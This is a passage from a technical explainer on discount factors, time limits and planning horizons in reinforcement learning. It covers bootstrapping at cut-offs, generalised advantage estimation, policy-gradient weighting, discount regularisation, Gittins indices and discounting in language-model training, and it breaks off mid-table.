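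Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed the effect on behaviour in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. In a small grid, goals in opposite corners gave rewards of 50 and 20, each move carried a penalty of 1, and training episodes lasted three steps. An agent that treated cut-offs as terminations always headed for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at cut-offs learned to head for the 50-point goal, which is the better policy when time is unlimited, even though many of those journeys took longer than a training episode.

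The correction also worked with PPO. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In another task, which had no natural end, a ball pushed a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, long enough to reach about one target. When run for 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

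The same mistake can harm algorithms that learn from stored experience. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different states, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading. Earlier work had found that a large store of past transitions badly slowed learning in one grid task. When Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store had almost no effect on learning.

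Bootstrapping at a cut-off is only as accurate as the value estimate of the last state. If episodes always start in the same place and stop early, the agent may never see the states after the cut-off, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. Gymnasium, the successor to the library of test environments they used, now reports terminations and cut-offs as separate signals, but the learning code still has to treat them differently.

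### When the agent needs a clock

If the time limit is part of the task, bootstrapping beyond it would be wrong, because later rewards don't count. The agent's state should then include the number of steps left, as in backward induction. Otherwise, the agent can learn only an average over situations with different values.

In Pardo and colleagues' simplest example, an agent can wait in a safe state for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 and land in a trap with a reward of −1 per step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time can't follow this plan, and if the task lasts more than one step, its best available policy is never to jump.

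In another example, a car waits in a slow queue, one place from the exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the car stays where it is. Rewards are undiscounted. With one step left, overtaking is better, with a 0.8 probability of success against 0.5 for staying. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking at once.

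On 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time to PPO's input improved its performance and stability. At γ = 0.99, PPO without this input often performed equally well at first but then stopped improving, because better agents reach the time limit more often. At γ = 1, it often failed completely. When given the remaining time, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which is the right behavior in a timed race but is useless if the robot should keep moving.

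A low γ can partly compensate for an agent's inability to observe the remaining time. Van Seijen and colleagues built a task with a 12-step limit, in which an agent with a high γ goes to a large reward first and runs out of time before it can collect a smaller one. With a low γ, it collects the small reward on the way and gets both. An agent that could observe the remaining time would find this plan without discounting. In language-model training, where a token limit can cut off an answer, the designer faces the same choice of whether to treat the limit as a real end or a cut-off.

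### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO and similar algorithms make an action more likely when it turns out better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The difference is the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). A separate value estimate V, the critic, helps to compute it. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combines bootstrapped estimates over different numbers of steps. It starts from the one-step error

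δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up later errors with decreasing weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the full discounted return minus V(sₜ). If the episode terminates, the last error contains no next value, but if the episode is cut off, the last error should include γ times the value of the last state.

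Although γ and λ appear as a product, they have different effects. The discount factor γ defines what the agent is trying to estimate, so lowering it reduces the weight of distant rewards even if the critic is perfect. The parameter λ determines how much the estimate relies on the critic. Lowering λ causes a systematic error only when the critic is wrong. If the critic is exact for the current policy, every temporal-difference error after the first averages zero, so any λ gives the correct advantage on average.

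If the critic is fixed and reward noise is independent across steps with standard deviation s, the advantage estimate Âₜ has variance s²/(1−(γλ)²). At γ = 0.99, its standard deviation is 7.1s for λ = 1, 2.9s for λ = 0.95 and s for λ = 0. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 cuts the standard deviation by more than half without changing the objective.

The benefit depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic is untrained and returns 0 everywhere, the estimate is the sum of the rewards discounted by γλ, so λ acts as a further discount. In the two-branch example with γ = 0.99, setting λ = 0.95 gives a combined discount of 0.9405, just above the breakpoint of 0.933, and the delayed branch still looks better, at 18.2 against 16.8. Setting λ = 0.9 gives a combined discount of 0.891, and the steady branch wrongly looks better, at 9.2 against 5.8. An accurate critic removes the error from this extra discounting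 at either setting.

### The discount missing from policy-gradient code

For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which policy-gradient methods should change a policy's parameters as

∇J = E[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. The discount enters twice. Within Q, it reduces the weight of rewards that come after step t. The outer factor γᵗ reduces the weight of step t as a whole, because that step lies t steps after the start. Common code keeps the discount in Q and leaves out γᵗ.

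Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that several popular algorithms were biased for this reason. He also proved that, for one set of decision processes, the biased algorithms correctly maximise average reward instead. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library. All eight left out the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms mentioned the omission.

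Nota and Thomas also proved that in episodic tasks the shortened update need not be the gradient of any objective. Their proof uses a task with two consecutive decisions, each with its own parameter. Differentiating a smooth objective by the first parameter and then the second must give the same result as the reverse order. Under the shortened update, one order gives γ times the result of the other. The two results differ whenever γ is below 1, so the update cannot be the gradient of a smooth objective.

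The update can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another example, an agent makes two choices and must take action 1 with the same probability p both times.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 | −1 |
| Second choice | −2, then 100 | 2, then −100 |

Action 1 is better both at γ = 0, where only the first reward counts, and without discounting. At γ = 0, the first choice pushes p up in proportion to 2p(1−p). The second choice should have no weight under the correct discounted update, but the shortened update gives it full weight and leaves out the 100 that follows, so it pushes p down in proportion to 4p(1−p). Because the downward push is larger, the agent ends up always taking action 2. Its return is then −1 at γ = 0 and −99 without discounting, the lowest possible in each case. Nota and Thomas state that longer tasks allow similar examples at γ = 0.99.

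An October 2026 revision made the paper's scope more precise. The theorem covers the exact update under the current policy. It does not directly apply to algorithms that reuse old experience or add a bonus for random actions, as SAC does, or to the temporary objective that PPO maximises on each batch of data.

### A partial gradient of the total reward

Restoring γᵗ has a serious drawback in practice. Many simulated control tasks last 1,000 steps and use γ = 0.99. The correct discounted gradient gives step 500 a weight of 0.0066, so the agent learns almost nothing from the second half of an episode, although designers usually judge it by total reward. Raising γ to 0.999 would match the task better, but Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) report in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that this rarely works well, and suggest noisier estimates or shrinking action gaps as possible reasons.

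Their analysis explains why the shortened update can still be useful. If every episode terminates, the undiscounted value of the starting state is a weighted sum of discounted values:

V₁(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + (1−γ) E[V_γ(s₁) + V_γ(s₂) + …].

The policy affects this sum through the discounted values and through the states the agent visits. Differentiating the values while holding the visits fixed gives exactly the shortened update, which is therefore part of the gradient of the total reward. The update omits the effect of current actions on which states the agent visits later, and that effect determines the outcome in the example with 100 and −100. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the update differs from the full undiscounted gradient by an amount at most proportional to 1−γ.

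Tang and colleagues also constructed a series of steps between a low discount γ and a higher one, γ′. The first approximation to V_γ′ is simply V_γ. The next one treats (γ′ − γ) times the estimated value of each next state as an extra reward and adds its discounted sum. Repeating this K times leaves an error of order

[(γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ)]^(K+1).

For a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, the ratio in brackets is 0.9. The approximations are 10, 19, 27.1 and so on, approaching the true value of 100. After ten corrections, the approximation is 68.6.

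Each correction also adds noise. In a test with ten states, ten sampled runs, γ = 0.2 and γ′ = 0.8, the error first fell as K grew and then rose slightly. When the starting estimates were noisier, a smaller K gave the lowest error.

The same series applies to the weights in the policy update. At K = 0, step t has the theorem's weight γᵗ. As K grows, the weight approaches (γ′)ᵗ, which is 1 at every step when γ′ = 1, as in common implementations. For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 1, the weight of step 500 is 0.7 per cent at K = 0, 4 per cent at K = 1 and 62 per cent at K = 5. A designer can therefore choose K to get an update between these two extremes, although no general rule gives the best K.

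### Correcting the weights or leaving them alone

Zhang and colleagues (2022) restored the γᵗ weighting in PPO and found that PPO without it did better in some tasks. They attribute this to the later steps, which help the neural network learn useful features even when the discounted objective gives them little weight. In *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, Che and colleagues (2023) instead train an extra network to estimate one correction for each state. This is less noisy than weighting every sample by γᵗ, but the agent has to learn one more quantity.

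Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the exact shortened update, without any correction, still converges to the best discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for every state and every non-terminal state can be a starting state. With separate parameters, a state's weight changes only how fast the agent improves its action there. Nota and Thomas's agent fails because one parameter controls both choices, so the weights determine which choice prevails. Neural networks also share parameters between states, so the guarantee does not cover them.

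For one common type of table, the softmax policy, Wang and colleagues also calculate which update is faster in the long run. With the same step size, the remaining error of the shortened update, divided by that of the correct one, tends to the average over states of

discounted share of visits / undiscounted share of visits,

both under the optimal policy. Suppose there are two states with undiscounted shares of 60 and 40 per cent. If discounting changes these to 80 and 20 per cent, the ratio is 0.92 and the shortened update is faster. If discounting changes them to 40 and 60 per cent, the ratio is 1.08 and it is slower.

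For other policies, they prove that the difference between the two directions shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. In episodic tasks, however, they bound the total difference between the two sets of visit shares by 2L(1−γ), where L is an upper bound on the expected length of an episode. With L = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this equals 20, but the difference can never exceed 2. The bound is informative only when the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is longer than L.

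The experiments with neural networks covered two small grid tasks and a swinging two-link arm, with ten runs per setting. The corrected and uncorrected agents generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the uncorrected agents often learned faster, although the corrected agents improved faster at first in some settings of one grid task.

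## Choosing a horizon when the model is uncertain

An agent can use its experience to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, and then plan with the estimated model. The simplest such agent treats its estimates as exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. Even with unlimited computation, this agent can get a better policy by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate the policy. An agent that accounts for its uncertainty has a reason to look further ahead.

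### How a long horizon magnifies model error

Suppose an agent chooses once between actions A and B. Either action can lead to a rich state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to a poor state, which gives no reward. A leads to the rich state with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and estimates each from 50 trials. One action also gives an immediate bonus of 0.5, which the agent knows about.

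The estimated difference between the two probabilities is typically off by about 0.1. The rich state's value, discounted back to the time of the choice, is γ/(1−γ), so this error shifts the comparison by about 0.1 at γ = 0.5, 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The table shows how often the agent wrongly chooses B and, in brackets, the average loss when evaluated with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Training γ | Bonus comes with A | Bonus comes with B |
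|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0% (0)** | 100% (9.4) |
| 0.9 | 6% (0.6) | 33% (3.1) |
| 0.99 | 14% (1.5) | **17% (1.6)** |

If the bonus comes with A, the action with the higher immediate reward is also the right one, and a longer horizon only adds noise. An agent with a short horizon chooses wrongly almost every time if the bonus comes with B. More data helps only the agent with the long horizon. With 5,000 trials of each action, the agent with γ = 0.99 almost always chooses A in both versions, while the agent with γ = 0.5 still chooses B when B has the bonus.

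### A bound with two parts

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) turned this trade-off into a general bound in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They define the planning loss as the value an agent gives up, in the worst state, by following the policy that is optimal for its estimated model and training discount γ instead of the truly optimal policy. They evaluate both policies in the real environment with the evaluation discount γₑ.

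Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and r_max, and has n samples of the next state for every action in every state. Then, with probability at least 1 − q, the planning loss is at most

(γₑ − γ) r_max / [(1−γₑ)(1−γ)] + [2r_max / (1−γ)²] × √( ln(2|S||A||Π_γ| / q) / (2n) ),

where |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some set of transition probabilities. The part before the plus sign limits the bias, the loss from using the lower discount even with a perfect model. It falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The rest limits the loss from errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

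For rewards up to 1, γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bias part of the bound is 0.09/(0.01 × 0.1) = 90. This guarantees very little, since no policy can lose more than 100. The bias part equals the difference between the two effective horizons, 100 and 10, because the proof allows for the loss of everything the shorter horizon leaves out. Some tasks come fairly close to this loss. If a steady branch gives a reward of 0.072 per step and a delayed branch gives 1 per step after 25 steps, an agent trained at 0.9 takes the steady branch and loses 70.6. For the market stall that sells umbrellas or sun hats, planning at any γ loses nothing, yet the bias part is still 90 when rewards are scaled to at most 1. The structural conditions of Jiang, Singh and Tewari distinguish these two kinds of task when the model is accurate.

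### Why more patience allows more overfitting

Jiang and colleagues compare γ to the settings that control a statistical model's complexity. A curve with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in a small data set. Similarly, a planner that can choose among many policies can pick one that fits the errors in its model.

If each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities, and any policy that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. When γ is close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, provided that the highest immediate reward is not the same in every state. For 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

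Raising the discount factor never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal for some transition probabilities. If a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, we can slow the task down so that each action leaves the agent where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise works as before. At γ = 0.99, every policy's value in the slower task is exactly ten times its value in the original task at γ = 0.9. The ranking of policies is unchanged, so the same policy is optimal in the slower task at the higher discount factor.

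The number of policies accounts for only a small part of the bound's growth, however, because it enters the bound through a logarithm. In the 10-state case with q = 0.05, going from one policy to all 1,024 raises the square-root term by 43 per cent. Between γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)² grows 10,000-fold. Most of the growth comes from the larger scale of the values and from errors that recur at every step. The same amplification affects agents without a model.

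The bound also indicates how fast the horizon should grow with data. If |Π_γ| stays at 1,024 and h is the effective horizon, the bound becomes 100 − h + 2ch², where c = √(6.8/n). It is smallest at h = 1/(4c), or about 0.096√n, so quadrupling the data doubles the horizon that minimizes the bound. These values are far too cautious for practical use. The minimizing horizon reaches 10 steps only at about 10,900 samples per action in each state, and even then the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 95 out of 100.

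### What the experiments found

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each problem, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions. The data sets averaged from 2.5 observations per action in each state at the smallest size to 25 at the largest. They then planned with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated the resulting policies at 0.99.

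Averaged over problems and data sets, the best training discount rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. This range corresponds to an effective horizon of about two or three steps, although the agents were evaluated with an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best discount also correlated positively with the amount of data in almost every individual problem.

In a related test, as γ increased, the value of the agent's policy in the estimated model kept rising, but its value in the real environment rose and then fell, as expected from overfitting.

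The best discounts are this low partly because the effect of an action fades within a few steps in a random ten-state problem, where every state leads to half of the others. A short horizon therefore causes little bias. The results show that the best discount can be far below the evaluation discount, but 0.5 would be a poor default for a task like the two-branch example.

The same pattern appeared when the model was exact but the planner could examine only part of it. UCT plans by simulating many possible futures from the current state and concentrating on the promising ones. Jiang and colleagues applied it to RockSample, a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision. An intermediate planning depth of at most 20 steps gave the highest reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

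Choosing γ in practice requires estimating performance without the true model, which Jiang and colleagues did by cross-validation. They divided the observed transitions into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and evaluated the policy with a discount of 0.99 in a model built from the third. They repeated this for each part and chose the γ with the highest average value. Fixed discounts of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some sample sizes, while cross-validation came close to the best of them at every size. Cross-validation is weaker with small data sets, because a model built from very few transitions looks less random than the real environment and can make a short-sighted policy appear better than it is.

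Data from similar tasks can also justify a longer horizon. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that faces a series of tasks with slightly different transition probabilities. For each new task, the agent mixes its new observations with the average from earlier tasks. After many tasks, the weight on that average is about 1/(1 + σ²m), where σ limits how far the probabilities differ between tasks and m is the number of new samples per action in each state. With σ = 0.1, the earlier tasks get 91 per cent of the weight at m = 10 and 9 per cent at m = 1,000. In a random problem with 10 states, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge reduced the planning loss and raised the best γ.

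### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

A regulariser is a change to the training objective that discourages a model from fitting noise, often by penalising large parameters. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove that lowering γ is exactly equivalent to adding a regulariser in temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy by bootstrapping.

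With discount γ, each update moves V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying this by γₑ/γ gives

(γₑ/γ) r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − [(γₑ − γ)/γ] V(s).

The first three terms are an ordinary update at the higher discount γₑ, with rewards scaled up by γₑ/γ. The last term is the contribution of a penalty wV(s)², with w = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). A smaller learning rate cancels the multiplication of the update by γₑ/γ. For γₑ = 0.99, lowering γ to 0.9 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.05 and rewards 1.1 times as large, while lowering it to 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 0.49 and nearly doubled rewards.

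The penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, which makes the estimates more alike and can remove differences caused only by noise. Amit and colleagues tested this on random 4 × 4 grids by estimating the values of a policy that moved at random, with an evaluation discount of 0.99. When data were scarce, using a lower discount greatly reduced the error. An ordinary penalty on squared parameters, with the discount left at 0.99, worked about as well. In larger tasks with function approximation, the two methods sometimes performed differently.

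A lower discount factor also helped more when the data covered all states about equally and when the process mixed slowly. With slow mixing, a short run may cover only one part of the grid, which makes the estimates noisier. The starting state also matters for longer, which makes a short horizon more harmful, but in these experiments the reduction in noise mattered more.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another way to restrict the planner, proposed in 2018. The agent keeps the full discount factor but plans as if it will sometimes act at random, which also reduces the number of policies that can be optimal.

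### Uneven data

Because the penalty depends on coverage, it gives the least correction to the estimates that need it most. States that appear often in the data contribute more to the total penalty, while a state that never appears contributes nothing.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, identified this problem for agents that plan with an estimated model, and Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, extended the analysis. Their central result reverses the earlier finding that a shared chance of reaching a central state acts like a lower discount. Planning at a lower γ gives the same policy as planning at γₑ with altered transition probabilities, in which every action has a share

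ε = (γₑ − γ)/γₑ

of its estimated probabilities replaced by one common distribution. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, ε is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

A statistician with little data might make a similar change by adding a few imaginary observations to the real ones. If an action has c real observations and k imaginary ones, the imaginary ones make up k/(c + k) of the total. A lower discount fixes this share for every action. If the share is 1/11, then k = c/10, so the lower discount in effect adds one imaginary observation to an action with ten real ones and 100 to an action with 1,000.

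Suppose there are ten states and an agent has tried one action once, which led to a jackpot. It has tried another action 1,000 times, which led to a good state 600 times. The table compares using the lower discount factor with adding five imaginary observations to each action, spread evenly over the ten states.

| Estimated probability | No correction | γ lowered from 0.99 to 0.9 | Five imaginary observations |
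|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot, 1 trial | 100% | 92% | 25% |
| Good state, 1,000 trials | 60% | 55% | 59.8% |

The lower discount distorts the reliable estimate and leaves the lucky result almost intact, whereas the imaginary observations change the lucky result much more than the reliable estimate. Rathnam and colleagues found in experiments that a uniform prior of the same strength for every action outperformed a lower discount across environments. They also derive a formula that sets the prior's strength separately for each action in each state.

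Jiang and colleagues assume the same number of samples for every action, so their bound can't reveal this problem. Real data rarely meet that assumption. A hospital's records, for instance, contain many cases of the usual treatment and few of the alternatives. Low or zero discount factors are nevertheless common in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly when data are scarce, according to Rathnam and colleagues.

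A second drawback is that the common distribution is the same for every action. This does little harm if actions lead to similar places, but it is a poor assumption in a maze, where each action leads to a different square.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand give a bound on the planning loss that depends on how much control the agent has. They measure loss at the Blackwell discount factor, which is γₑ here. The bound combines the bias bound from the section on distant outcomes, a matching expression for states in which the estimated model leads to the wrong action, and (1−γ)/(1−γₑ) times the model's own loss at the training discount. This multiplier is 10 when γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99. In random problems, their bound was tighter than that of Jiang and colleagues when the model was accurate or γ was close to 1.

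They then apply the same quantities to an agent that receives only partial observations and acts on a summary of its history. Their results support shorter horizons especially in this setting. For example, an agent may face two closed doors without knowing which one hides a prize. If it knew the state, it would be certain of what each door leads to, so its choice would have the greatest possible effect on what happens next. Without that knowledge, either door gives it a 50 per cent chance of the prize. Its choice then has no effect on the distribution of what it experiences next, and looking further ahead can't improve that choice.

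The conclusion changes if the agent can also listen at a door before opening one. Listening and opening a door lead to different states of knowledge, so the agent's choice now affects what comes next and the bound is no longer small. The case for a short horizon under partial observation is therefore weakest when the agent can act to reduce its uncertainty.

A related case is a hospital allocating beds in a pandemic, where the main uncertainty is the number of future patients. Suppose a patient in a bed today has a 0.8 probability of still being there tomorrow, and the same probability of staying each day after that. A forecast for ten days ahead then has a weight of only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 in today's decision, even without discounting. At γ = 0.99 per day, the combined discount factor is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, and the effective horizon is about five days. Patients' departures already limit the effect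 of errors in distant forecasts, so the hospital has less to gain from lowering γ.

### Planning depth with learned models

In robotics and control, the model is often a neural network that predicts the next state. The agent plans by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors accumulate. In a chaotic system, they grow roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate per step. A model with a tenth of the initial error therefore stays accurate for only ln(10)/λ more steps, or about 46 steps when λ = 0.05.

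In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) compared a model's predictable range with the best planning depth. The task was Acrobot, in which a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint has to swing its tip above a given height. For two learned models, the estimated ranges were 82 and 156 steps, and the best depths were half those, at 41 and 78. With the first model, the arm succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts at a depth of 41 and in none at depths of 164 or more. At those longer depths, the planner was optimising a sequence of events that would not happen.

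The ratio of one half is only a rough estimate. The experiment used three training runs, and each depth reported for the first model (41, 82 and 164) is double the previous one, so the best depth could differ considerably from 41. Wang also calls the overall test inconclusive. Planning to the full predictable range needed no tuning and solved the task, but its return of −282 was slightly worse than the −264 at the best depth tested.

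*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar limit on four control tasks, with an agent that replans from a real observation at every step. The best planning depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the return on three tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the default of 6, and planning took three to five times as long.

Planning too few steps ahead causes a different failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planners compared predicted states with a target image. A planner that predicted five steps ahead could not identify which actions led towards a target 20 steps away. When it predicted as many steps as the target was away, it again ranked expert actions reliably, up to the 20 steps tested. For the same amount of computation, predicting further ahead also raised success more than replanning frequently did.

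These findings are compatible because the distance to the nearest informative reward sets a minimum depth, while the accuracy of the model sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no depth works well, and the agent needs a better model or an informative terminal value at the end of a short plan. The maximum can also vary within a task, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate depth for each state according to the accumulated model error around it. This approach learned more efficiently than the comparison methods did.

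### The value of an untried option

All these agents treat their data as given. An agent that accounts for its uncertainty can instead choose actions to gain information, which is more valuable when the agent has more time left to use it.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a familiar option that gives a reward of x per step and an untried one that gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. At first, the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it expects a reward of 0.5 from the first try. With one step left, it should try the new option only if x is below 0.5.

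With two steps left and no discounting, the first try also provides information. A success raises the new option's expected payment to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. If x lies between these values, the agent stays with the new option after a success and returns to the familiar option after a failure. Its expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½x, which equals the familiar option's 2x at x ≈ 0.556. With three steps left, this threshold rises to 0.591.

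For an unlimited future with discounting, this threshold is called the Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins. He showed in the 1970s that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal, provided that the options are independent and change only when the agent tries them. The indices for the new option are:

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
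| After one failure | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After two failures | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

At γ = 0.95, the index of the untried option is 0.76. Its expected first payment is 0.5 at every γ, so the rest of the index is the value of what the agent may learn. If the familiar option pays 0.6, an agent with γ = 0.5 never tries the untried option. An agent with γ = 0.9 tries it and gives up if the first attempt fails. An agent with γ = 0.99 continues after one failure but gives up if the second attempt fails too.

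### When discounting stops an agent from testing

In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) tested how discounting affects an agent that gets an explicit bonus for information. The agent knows how the environment works but not which of several hidden states it is in. It can give up some reward to run noisy tests before it makes a final choice. They compared this agent with a planner that looked equally far ahead but considered only reward.

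Their Diagnosis task has four possible conditions. Each test gives a reward of −1, and the final choice gives 10 if right and −50 if wrong. Their Bandit task has four options. Each test gives a reward of −0.5, and the final choice gives 10 or 1. The table shows the percentage of correct final choices over 500 episodes.

| γ | Diagnosis: with bonus | Diagnosis: reward only | Bandit: with bonus | Bandit: reward only |
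|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.4 | **88.0** | 59.2 | **64.0** |
| 0.95 | **89.2** | 88.2 | 60.4 | **63.4** |
| 0.99 | **97.2** | 90.2 | **85.6** | 63.6 |
| 1 | **97.4** | 89.6 | **86.2** | 70.0 |

The bonus gives negligible or no advantage at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, but a large one at 0.99. The number of tests is also higher at 0.99. On Bandit, the agent with the bonus made about two tests at the lower discount factors and five at 0.99. In the main text, Cooper and Velasquez call performance robust across these discount factors and expect discounting to cause slightly more early exploration, but the results in their appendix contradict both claims.

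They explain the sudden change by saying that discounting cuts the horizon below the number of tests the agent needs. The loss from delay explains it more directly. Each test postpones the final reward by a step, which lowers the value of a nearly certain reward of 10 by about 1 at γ = 0.9, 0.5 at γ = 0.95 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, this loss is twice the penalty for the Bandit test itself.

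Answering correctly more often did not always increase the reward much. On Diagnosis at γ = 0.99, the agent with the bonus was right 7 percentage points more often, which added about 4.2 to its reward, but it ran about four more tests, each with a penalty of 1, so the two agents' average rewards were nearly equal, at −1.56 and −1.65. On Bandit, where the penalty for testing is smaller, the reward rose from 5.53 to 6.23 with the bonus. In a third task, with only one kind of test, both agents were right at least 99 per cent of the time at every discount factor.

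### Why the two agents need opposite adjustments

A certainty-equivalent agent gains nothing from a long horizon when choosing between a familiar and an untried option. If its first attempt at the new option fails, it estimates that option's success rate at zero and never tries it again, at any γ. It places no value on information because its plans don't account for the possibility of discovering that an estimate was wrong. Where its actions do have delayed effects, as in the choice between A and B, a higher γ gives more weight to estimates it treats as exact, so lowering γ limits the damage from errors in them.

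An agent that accounts for its uncertainty plans over its beliefs as well as the state of the environment, so it considers what it might observe and how those observations would change its later actions. If its initial beliefs match the range of tasks it faces and it can compute the best plan exactly, planning at the evaluation discount gives the highest expected return by definition. A lower γ can't raise that return, and it can stop the agent from running a test that would have increased it overall.

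Rathnam and colleagues show that lowering the discount factor produces the same policy as mixing a single shared distribution into the data. A lower discount factor is therefore a crude substitute for prior beliefs when an agent has none. An agent that already has a suitable prior would be correcting for the same uncertainty twice if it also lowered its discount factor.

If the prior is wrong, however, an agent that relies on it is exposed to the same kind of error as the first agent. In Diagnosis, the tests were right 80 per cent of the time. When Cooper and Velasquez had the agent assume 85 per cent, its share of correct choices fell from 97.4 to 88.8 per cent. Exact planning over beliefs is also impossible in most large tasks, so real agents approximate it and may again do better with a shorter horizon.

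The right adjustment also depends on whether the agent can still act on what it learns. A clinic that computes a fixed treatment policy from old records can't benefit from information that arrives later, so it has reason to consider a lower γ or, better, a stronger prior for the treatments it has rarely used. If the clinic runs a trial first, it should value the trial's information using the full evaluation discount factor, but it can still use a lower γ when it computes the final policy from the results.

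## Discounting and length limits in language-model training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and each action adds the next token to that text. When the model emits an end marker or reaches a token limit, a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. All earlier rewards are 0.

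Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, and it is finite because answer length is capped. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values.

### The price of a longer answer

With γ below 1, a correct answer of L tokens is worth about γ^L, so a longer correct answer is worth less than a shorter one.

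| γ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A discount factor of 0.99, common in other reinforcement learning tasks, would reduce the value of a correct 1,000-token answer to almost zero. Even a discount factor much closer to 1 can change which policy is best. For example, one way of answering might succeed 80 per cent of the time and take 400 tokens, while another succeeds 82 per cent of the time and takes 900. They have equal value when 0.8γ⁴⁰⁰ = 0.82γ⁹⁰⁰, or γ = (0.8/0.82)^(1/500) ≈ 0.99995, and the shorter one is better for any smaller γ.

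| γ | 80% success, 400 tokens | 82% success, 900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
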